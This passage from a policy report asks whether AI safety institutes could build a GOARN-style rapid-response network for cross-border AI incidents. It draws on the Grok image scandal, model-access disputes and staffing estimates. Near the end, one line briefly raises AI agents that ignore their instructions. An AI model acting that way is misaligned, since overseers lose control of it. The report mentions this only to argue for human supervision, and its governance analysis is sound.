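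Britain's case shows that a regulator can start quickly and still take a long time to reach a decision. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* (2026). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue if it finds that X broke the law, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). But it must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company reply.

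On 3 February Ofcom explained that its investigation could not include xAI. The Online Safety Act covers the spread of illegal images on X, but it limits Ofcom's ability to investigate how a standalone chatbot creates them (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) reported the same day that the data protection regulator could investigate xAI, but only over its use of personal data.

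On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. By then, a British member of parliament had sued xAI over misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law (JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026)). A minister had also told parliament that the government had taken new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to a debate published by Westminster Brief.

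### What the AI institutes did

None of the AI institutes is publicly known to have taken part in the response, with the partial exception of the EU's AI Office, whose parent body, the European Commission, acted against X. British MPs tried to find out whether the UK institute had tested Grok before the images appeared. A Commons text of 3 February, in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026), records a complaint that this was unclear. It was also unclear whether anyone had given the institute the information it would have needed.

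The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered on 10 February that the institute regularly tests models from leading developers and works with them to fix weaknesses (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). He would not say which models, citing commercial and security reasons. His 5 March answer to a second question, also on Parallel Parliament, was no more informative.

In the May debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million images. Her criticism is fair if the institute tested Grok's image safeguards. But the institute might never have had access to Grok, or it might have found the weakness and been unable to make xAI fix it. The secrecy makes it impossible to tell which happened, and therefore to learn anything about how well the institute's tests work.

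The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed a testing agreement with xAI on 5 May, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The agreement came four months after the worst of the Grok incident and allows the government to evaluate models before and after release. That could help with a future incident, although the agreement is mainly about national security.

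### Were experts the missing ingredient?

The Grok incident is weak evidence for a shortage of experts. Nobody needed a specialist to detect the problem, because users were posting the images in public. Stopping it didn't require solving a hard technical problem either, since xAI managed to block the images in some countries.

Experts might still have caught the weakness before release, and afterwards they could have checked independently whether xAI's fix worked in every country and language. NAAIMES members know how to do this kind of work from their joint tests. But they would have needed access to Grok, and companies can often refuse to be tested.

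The bigger gap was in legal authority. If other institutes had lent Ofcom a dozen AI engineers in January, it would still have had no power to investigate xAI under the Online Safety Act. The institutes could not have filled this gap themselves, since only the EU's office had a regulatory role, according to CSIS's survey of members' functions in 2024.

Just Security puts more of the blame on poor coordination. It says governments clearly wanted to act, but the response failed for lack of infrastructure. The argument is partly convincing. xAI could do the minimum in each country because no group of governments demanded the same fix at the same time. But better coordination would not have made the images illegal where the law allowed them, and Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok without help from abroad.

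Other AI incidents may be quite different. Just Security calls Grok an easy case, because the harm was obvious and nobody defends sexual images of children. If AI agents in several banks began making strange payments for reasons nobody understood, regulators would have ample power over the banks but might have too few people who could work out what had gone wrong. Pooled experts would help much more then than they could have with Grok.

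### A rapid response network

Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of AI institutes. Members would bind themselves to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crossed a border. Large economies would also sign agreements to notify each other of incidents, similar to nuclear hotlines. A regulator that received a warning would have a legal duty to respond as far as its country's laws allowed.

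The proposed members are the institutes of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, plus China. This group differs from NAAIMES, which does not include India or China. Just Security nevertheless proposes that the existing network set up the notification system, provided that China's own network of AI safety organisations can join.

This plan is closer to the International Health Regulations than to GOARN, because members would send each other information but not lend people. The deadlines in the regulations are backed by a treaty. AI institutes, however, are technical bodies, so their governments would have to make any binding promise for them.

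The deadline would have made little difference in the Grok incident, which was already public. It would help more when only one government or company can see an incident, but sharing is also hardest in those cases. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared more widely. Governments may also withhold findings that bear on national security, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

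Members would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that triggers for international action only work if it is clear who has which data at each stage. Otherwise a government could miss the deadline because it did not realise that the time limit had begun to run.

China's membership is probably the hardest part politically. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and suggested admitting specific Chinese researchers or organisations with limited rights. China may not want to join on those terms, as it hopes to build an alternative structure for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

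The two governments have begun to deal with each other directly. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. Britain is pursuing a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The Prime Minister's Office announced it on 30 November. Both are arrangements between governments, and no role for NAAIMES in either has been made public.

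### Should NAAIMES handle incidents?

The case for giving the network this job predates the Grok incident. *Safer together* (2024), an article on the OECD's AI policy site based on work by The Future Society, appeared just before the network's first meeting. It argues that a failure in one country could quickly affect others, and that the institutes could respond faster if they agreed in advance how to share data, evaluate models together and contact each other in an emergency. It also suggests that some institutes might specialise in incident response.

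The article also proposes a secretariat. Its staff could move between member countries, stay permanently in one of them, or work within an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD. The last option most resembles GOARN's place within WHO. Being hosted this way would give the secretariat legal protection and steadier funding, but the host's procedures could slow its work. NAAIMES has so far rotated its leadership among members, and the article warns that this can make a network lose its institutional memory.

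Wilkinson and colleagues similarly found from past crises that governments cope better when they can use existing institutions and technical contacts, as cybersecurity experts did during the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. AI institutes have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. The Chatham House paper accepts that politicians would first have to settle which national authority is in charge and find the money.

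At about the same time as *Safer together*, CSIS argued for giving the network a narrower role. It said the network could not work on every part of AI safety and should do a few projects well, starting with a research agenda and then a common approach to testing. It also warned that the law might prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. Because CSIS was advising on the network's first steps, it did not rule out incident work later. Adan and colleagues take a middle position. They also favour work that suits the institutes' technical skills, but they include agreeing on definitions of AI incidents.

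The narrow view fits what the members can do now, since most have small staffs and no power to order a company to change its product. The shared testing methods they are developing would also help in a crisis, because institutes that test the same failing model in different ways could easily get contradictory results and waste days arguing about them.

But if the network stays out of incidents altogether, its members will have to wait until a crisis to decide whom to call and what they may share, which is the slowest part of the work. A contact list and a few agreed definitions would take little staff time and would not turn the network into a regulator. A promise to investigate incidents would be a much bigger step, because an institute with 25 people might have to drop most of its other work to keep it.

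## Which GOARN features would work for AI institutes

During the SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 outbreaks, national staff did most of the work, and visiting experts added a few skills that the country lacked. The visitors could do little until the government let them see patients, samples and records. Officials who had already been warned caused some of the worst delays, in Guangdong in 2003 and at WHO in 2014. Borrowed AI experts would probably also play a supporting role in national responses that succeed or fail mainly for other reasons.

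Each of the three emergencies had a different shortage. During SARS, the cause was unknown at first, and 13 laboratories identified it within a month. The cause of the West African Ebola epidemic was known early, but WHO was slow to escalate and then had too few people. In 2020, many countries needed experts at the same time, so senior experts stayed home.

An AI incident could resemble any of these. If criminals used a model to attack one country, other countries' institutes would be free to help, as GOARN's partners were when Ebola struck Uganda in 2000. A hidden fault in a widely used model would be more like COVID-19.

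### Who holds the evidence

A health ministry that invites GOARN can usually give the visiting experts access to its own hospitals. An AI institute may have little to show them beyond the damage, because a company in another country often holds the other evidence, including the model, internal test results, and logs of what users asked and what the model did.

The company's own government can also block access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary put Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which cut off foreign governments, companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for all users. GOARN's basic method of sending an expert to where the problem is would have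 failed under this order, because a Korean specialist who flew to Anthropic's offices would still have been a foreign national.

The US government soon changed its policy on Mythos again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that keeping such models from foreign institutes does not make the United States better prepared for a global crisis involving AI, such as a financial crash. The restrictions also worried the institutes. According to Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026), delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to give them relevant information before it took similar action again.

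Even Britain's institute, which regularly tests models from the leading developers, cannot count on access. Companies submit models voluntarily, and in early September Anthropic declined to submit its latest one (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

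The White House had dropped this request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister then said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

These disputes were about testing before release. A government might be more generous to an ally whose hospitals were under attack, or it might be more cautious because the model would by then have proved dangerous. The British hold was reversed about two weeks after it was first reported. That is a modest delay for a testing programme, but an entire incident could be over in less time.

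### Secrets, hours and a small pool

A company that agrees to help may still limit who can examine its models. Outside evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Without it, they are less able to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). But more access also exposes more trade secrets, and members of NAAIMES host competing companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Mistral in France. An American company could reasonably worry that a French official who studies its safeguards will be working for Mistral within months.

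Government secrecy could also limit what experts share. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only with countries that already exchange intelligence with them and have secure facilities. Four of the ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If Kenya asked for help, a British expert with the right security clearance might be able to examine the model but not tell Kenya's government everything they found. Under GOARN, a health ministry can normally read the report of the expert it invited.

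AI incidents may also move much faster than outbreaks. Attackers who automate their work with an AI model can hit many targets in one night, so the most valuable help might be a few hours of advice on the first day. And there are far fewer institutions to ask, with ten in NAAIMES compared to more than 390 in GOARN.

### Members, focal points and requests

NAAIMES already has institutional membership, and GOARN's whole record supports it, since only an employer can release an expert on full pay.

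NAAIMES's membership is too narrow. Each member takes part through a government body, so if a government ordered its institute to stop cooperating, the network would probably lose that country's experts altogether. GOARN has more ways to stay in touch with a country's experts. For example, California's health department joined after the United States left WHO. NAAIMES could admit universities, cybersecurity agencies and non-profit testers. Adan and colleagues propose tiers of membership, in which only core members with strong cybersecurity would have full access to shared resources. They would admit companies as observers at most, because companies with more influence might capture the network or appear to.

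Focal points would be the easiest feature to copy. During COVID-19, some did not realise that GOARN was still sending people, and Salmon and colleagues recommend regular refresher sessions. An AI focal point would also have to be available at any hour, as the national contact centres under the International Health Regulations already are, and have authority to release a colleague for a few days. A duty rota would therefore work better than a single named official.

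GOARN's written requests are also worth copying, because they help partners offer people who suit the job, as they did for Ethiopia in 2017. In a request for AI experts, the requester would also need to state which model is involved, what evidence they already have, whether the company has agreed to help, and who may see the results.

Institutes have begun to work out what else belongs in such a request. UK AISI describes two papers by its partners. In one, France's institute advises evaluators with little time to first establish which decision their work will inform, then run light tests before deeper ones. A request could therefore open with the decision, such as whether to disconnect a hospital's records system. In the other, Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. The fault may lie in the software that connects a model to patient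 records, so the request should describe that software too.

### Choosing and paying the experts

GOARN leaves the final choice of expert to the government that asked for help, but COVID-19 showed that this choice depends heavily on WHO's screening. A small AI institute would need the same kind of screening, because it might be asking for help in a subject it does not understand well.

The requester's choice would also have less effect in AI, because a company could refuse to work with the chosen expert or its government could forbid it to cooperate. Members could settle much of this in advance by exchanging lists of candidates and marking the people they would accept. Companies could likewise mark the people they would give access to their models. During an incident, the requester would then choose from people whom it and the company had already approved.

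GOARN's salary rule should work for short AI missions. All members are public bodies that already pay their experts, and a week's absence is much less of a burden on an institute than the month or more that GOARN often asks for. But relying on goodwill is risky, because few partners in the survey by Parry and colleagues arranged cover for staff who deployed. An institute with 25 people would probably find arranging cover at least as hard.

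For longer missions, someone other than the sending institute could pay. WHO has a separate arrangement with standby partners, organisations that hold the experts' contracts and send them for an initial three to six months. The costs listed in WHO's staff manual include salary, insurance, travel and a 7% management fee. A shared fund could cover such costs for small AI institutes. Having the sender pay can also create a conflict of interest, because an expert employed by the company's home government may hesitate to embarrass an important national business. The requester should at least know who employs the expert and whether that employer has agreements with the company.

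### A secretariat members can trust

The SARS response is the best argument for a central secretariat. WHO could bring competing laboratories together in a weekend partly because it did not compete with them.

NAAIMES has a coordinator, Britain, but no neutral host. A permanent secretariat in one country could be stable and efficient, but *Safer together* warns that other members might think the host was setting the priorities. An international organisation such as the OECD would look more neutral and could share costs in proportion to members' GDP, but the article adds that its slow procedures could make it harder for companies to provide access to their models. Adan and colleagues would give permanent places in the secretariat to the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotate a few others. This would bring in expertise but also give a permanent role to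 the government that controls access to most of the leading models.

For emergencies, a secretariat could start with very limited powers. Its staff would circulate requests, check that candidates meet the requirements, and keep the contact list current. They would not hold company secrets. Britain could do this now as coordinator. Members would have more reason to move the job to an international organisation if the secretariat began to judge between governments or handle evidence.

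### Training together

GOARN's experience strongly supports joint training, at least as a way to keep a network going. In Parry and colleagues' survey, 35 of 47 partners gave training and skill-building as a reason for taking part in GOARN, while 30 gave international deployments. Partners can also share the teaching. *Creating solutions for a better response* (Salmon, Takagi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese, Japanese and German partners ran joint training in 2024. This is encouraging because no single partner had all the disciplines needed to run GOARN's outbreak exercise.

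NAAIMES members have practised testing models together, but they chose the models and set their own timetable. An emergency drill would start without warning, involve a real company's legal department, and give members incomplete evidence. The organisers should also count the requests that nobody could meet. Even a simple drill would reveal practical faults, such as a phone number that nobody answers at weekends.

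### Working remotely

Remote analysis is the GOARN feature that suits AI best, because AI experts can often examine a model from their own desks, whereas the SARS laboratories had to post samples across borders. Remote work also makes it easier for countries to share an expert. During COVID-19, an infection control expert based at WHO's regional office supported Brunei and Laos on a single mission, but had to travel to both.

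The main change would be to let experts examine evidence without copying it. A company could let approved experts use the model through a connection it monitors. Or the company's home institute could keep the logs in a secure room and answer foreign colleagues' questions about them. If neither is acceptable, the experts could design tests for the company's staff to run. They could include a few cases whose results they already know, to check that the company is reporting honestly.

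Experts would also have to decide what to tell other members. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks. Adan and colleagues suggest a secure channel like the one that the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, helps provide for national financial investigators. Such a channel would protect information in transit, but an institute would still need permission to send it. Under an order like the one in June 2026, a foreign expert also could not use the model, even remotely.

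Someone also has to be on site to preserve the damaged computers before a technician wipes them, and to explain to hospital managers what has happened.

### Pressing for escalation

The 2014 Ebola outbreak supports letting partners raise the alarm, because GOARN's Steering Committee recognised the danger before WHO's leaders acted on it. The committee could write to WHO's director-general. No one in NAAIMES has powers like the director-general's, so members would have to decide who should receive a warning. They could agree, for example, that if two institutes consider an incident serious, the coordinator must inform every member's government and the company involved within a day. Requiring two institutes to agree would make it harder for one to damage a foreign competitor of its own country's companies with a false alarm.

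Such a warning would not force anyone to act. In July, delegates in Seoul asked the US government for earlier information, but in September the White House still asked companies to hold their models back from Britain. Even an unsuccessful warning, though, would show that ministers had known about the danger, and it would take little effort to arrange.

### An invented incident

The following incident and its timings are invented. Criminals use AI agents to break into the pharmacy systems of several hospitals in a country whose AI institute has 20 staff. The agents run on a model from a foreign company. Both the affected country and the company's home country belong to NAAIMES, which in this example has copied GOARN's procedure unchanged.

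| GOARN step | What happens | Hours since the alert | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and assessment | The national cybersecurity agency traces the attack to agents running on the company's model. The institute wants three experts and the logs of the attackers' accounts | 0–8 | Moves |
| Decision to ask | The health ministry, the police and the cybersecurity agency each think another should sign the request | 8–20 | Stalls |
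| Circulation and offers | Four institutes offer six people. The company's home institute knows the model best but needs its government's permission | 20–36 | Stalls in part |
| Choice | The small institute picks three of the six | 36–38 | Moves |
| Contract and clearance | No agreement covers the experts' liability or lets them see hospital data | 38 to about 130 | Stalls |
| Work | The company will release its logs only to its own government or under a court order | From about 130 | Stalls, perhaps for weeks |

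The experts begin on the sixth day and still cannot see the most important evidence.

Calling the company would have been the fastest way to get help. If its staff believed the institute's warning, they could close the attackers' accounts within an hour, without any experts crossing a border. So the small institute needs an emergency contact at every major developer, and the developers need a way to verify the caller's identity.

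Closing the accounts might not end the attack, because the criminals could switch to another company's model or to one they had downloaded. With a downloaded model, there would be no company logs to read and no accounts to close. Foreign experts would be more useful at this stage, because they could help identify the new model, warn its developer, and check which other hospitals the agents had entered.

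Preparation could remove several of the delays. The government could decide in advance who signs a request. The contract and the clearance could also be ready, since the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team (2021) tells its experts that they can prepare much of GOARN's paperwork beforehand. It also tells them not to travel until the contract is signed, so a missing signature would keep an expert from leaving.

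The logs are harder to get. Just Security mentions an existing channel for urgent cooperation, the round-the-clock contact network under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It is open only to countries that have joined the convention and covers only certain kinds of police work. An attack on hospitals is a crime, so the police might get the logs this way, but they might not be free to show them to visiting AI experts. If a model gave hospitals wrong drug doses because of a fault, there might be no crime to investigate, and the network could not be used.

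The most realistic compromise is for the company's home institute to read the logs and tell the small institute's staff what they need to know. This protects the company's secrets and could save days. However, the small institute would have to trust a foreign government not to leave out anything important. Both governments should agree to this in advance.

### How many people could the institutes spare?

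If ten institutes had 300 technical staff between them and could release 5% at any one time, they could supply 15 people. GOARN has had about 13 people deployed on an average day, so 15 would be a respectable number for a small incident. But GOARN's partners provided 120 people for Uganda in 2000, and the institutes would have to release 40% of their staff to match that.

If the same incident hits the members' own countries, they might need 80% of those 15 people at home, leaving three. A week has 168 hours, so covering one job day and night takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and usually five. The full group could cover three such jobs, but the remaining three people could not cover even one for long.

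The total also doesn't show how much depends on the largest member. For example, one institute might have 150 staff and the other nine about 17 each.

| Situation | From the large institute | From the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident in one country | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Members need 80% of the supply at home | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Large institute does not take part | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Both problems at once | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

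These figures are averages, and the small institutes are actually worse off, because five per cent of 17 people is less than one person. The nine would supply nine people if each sent someone anyway, but if each decided it could not spare a whole person, the entire pool would come from the large institute.

Such an imbalance is quite plausible. If the other nine institutes each had the typical budget of around $10 million in 2024, Britain accounted for roughly 40% of the combined budget. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supplied a smaller share of GOARN's deployments, perhaps a quarter, and its withdrawal was still a serious loss. *Safer together* sees advantages in letting institutes specialise, including in incident response, but warns that members who rely on one another could suffer badly if a political dispute ended the cooperation.

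The 5% assumption matters most. If institutes could release 10%, the pool would double to 30 experts in an ordinary incident and to six in a shared one. The calculation also treats all experts as interchangeable. An incident in Japanese hospitals might need somebody who reads Japanese, understands AI agents and has permission to see the company's logs, and a pool of 15 may contain nobody who meets all three requirements.

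### AI agents as surge labour

AI agents could do much of the work. They can search millions of log entries for signs of the same attacker, try thousands of variations on a suspicious prompt, translate evidence and draft reports. An institute can also run many copies at once. If both countries have enough computing power, an emergency in one does not leave the other short of agents, as it would if they were sharing experts.

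Suppose agents can do two-thirds of an expert's job, but a person must still do the rest, including checking the agents' results and dealing with officials. Even if the agents worked instantly, each expert could handle at most three times as much work. The three experts left in the shared emergency could then do the work of nine, which is a big improvement but still less than the original 15.

People will probably need to do a smaller share of the marking as models improve. Newer models may well agree with human markers more often than the models in the network's third joint test did, but an institute should measure this before an incident, using cases that people have already marked.

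Agents could also free experts to travel by taking over part of their routine testing, so that employers could cover their absence more easily. This might be the simplest way to raise the 5%, because the agents would be doing familiar work under familiar supervision.

Institutes would need to choose carefully which models their agents use. An agent built on the model under investigation might have the same fault. An agent built on a competitor's model could expose the first company's secrets if the logs passed through the competitor's servers. An institute could also lose its agents overnight, as any foreign institute relying on Mythos 5 would have in June 2026. Every institute therefore needs at least one capable model that it can run on its own computers.

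Some jobs should stay with trusted people even if agents become better at the technical analysis. A company needs somebody to hold responsible if its secrets leak. A minister deciding whether to disconnect hospitals will want to question a person who can explain the evidence and answer for the advice. Somebody also has to decide what the agents may see and when to stop them, especially if the incident involves agents that ignored their instructions.

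### Volunteers, a roster or a standing team

AI institutes could ask for volunteers after each incident, keep a roster of people who have already passed the necessary checks, or employ a small team with no other job. The sizes and times below are estimates for a pool of 300 staff.

| | Volunteers for each event | Pre-cleared roster | Standing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 15 if 5% are free | 30 names, perhaps 15 free | 6 people |
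| First useful work | After several days | Within a day | Within an hour or two |
| Cost in quiet times | Almost nothing | Annual checks and drills | Six salaries and equipment |
| Main weakness | Contracts and clearances start after the alert | The people may be busy at home | Too small for a large incident |
| Closest health example | GOARN | CDC's Global Rapid Response Team | UK Public Health Rapid Support Team |

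Volunteers would be enough for slow problems, such as a disagreement between two institutes about a test result. Relying on volunteers is too slow for emergencies, as the hospital example shows. GOARN can sometimes make up for this by drawing on a large pool of experts, but the institutes cannot.

A standing team would start fastest. Six people would be 2% of the institutes' staff and could keep one person on duty at all times, with a little room for holidays and illness. The members would have to agree on who employs the team. If one government did, it could withdraw the team or use it for its own priorities. The team might also have little to do for months, though it could run drills and keep the contact list current.

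The roster looks like the best choice for now because it costs little and removes the delays that institutes can control. Each person on it would already have a model contract, a security check, a declaration of financial interests, and approval from the companies willing to give it. Members should test the roster every few months by asking who could start that day, because people on it may not be free.

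A roster would still need somebody to answer the first call. Two or three institutes in different time zones could share this duty, so that it is always daytime at one of them. The duty officer would call the company and then the people on the roster.

The case for a full standing team would be stronger if incidents became frequent or drills showed that even a day's delay did serious harm. Neither a roster nor a standing team would be much use without access to the company's evidence, so members should negotiate that access before paying for a standing team.
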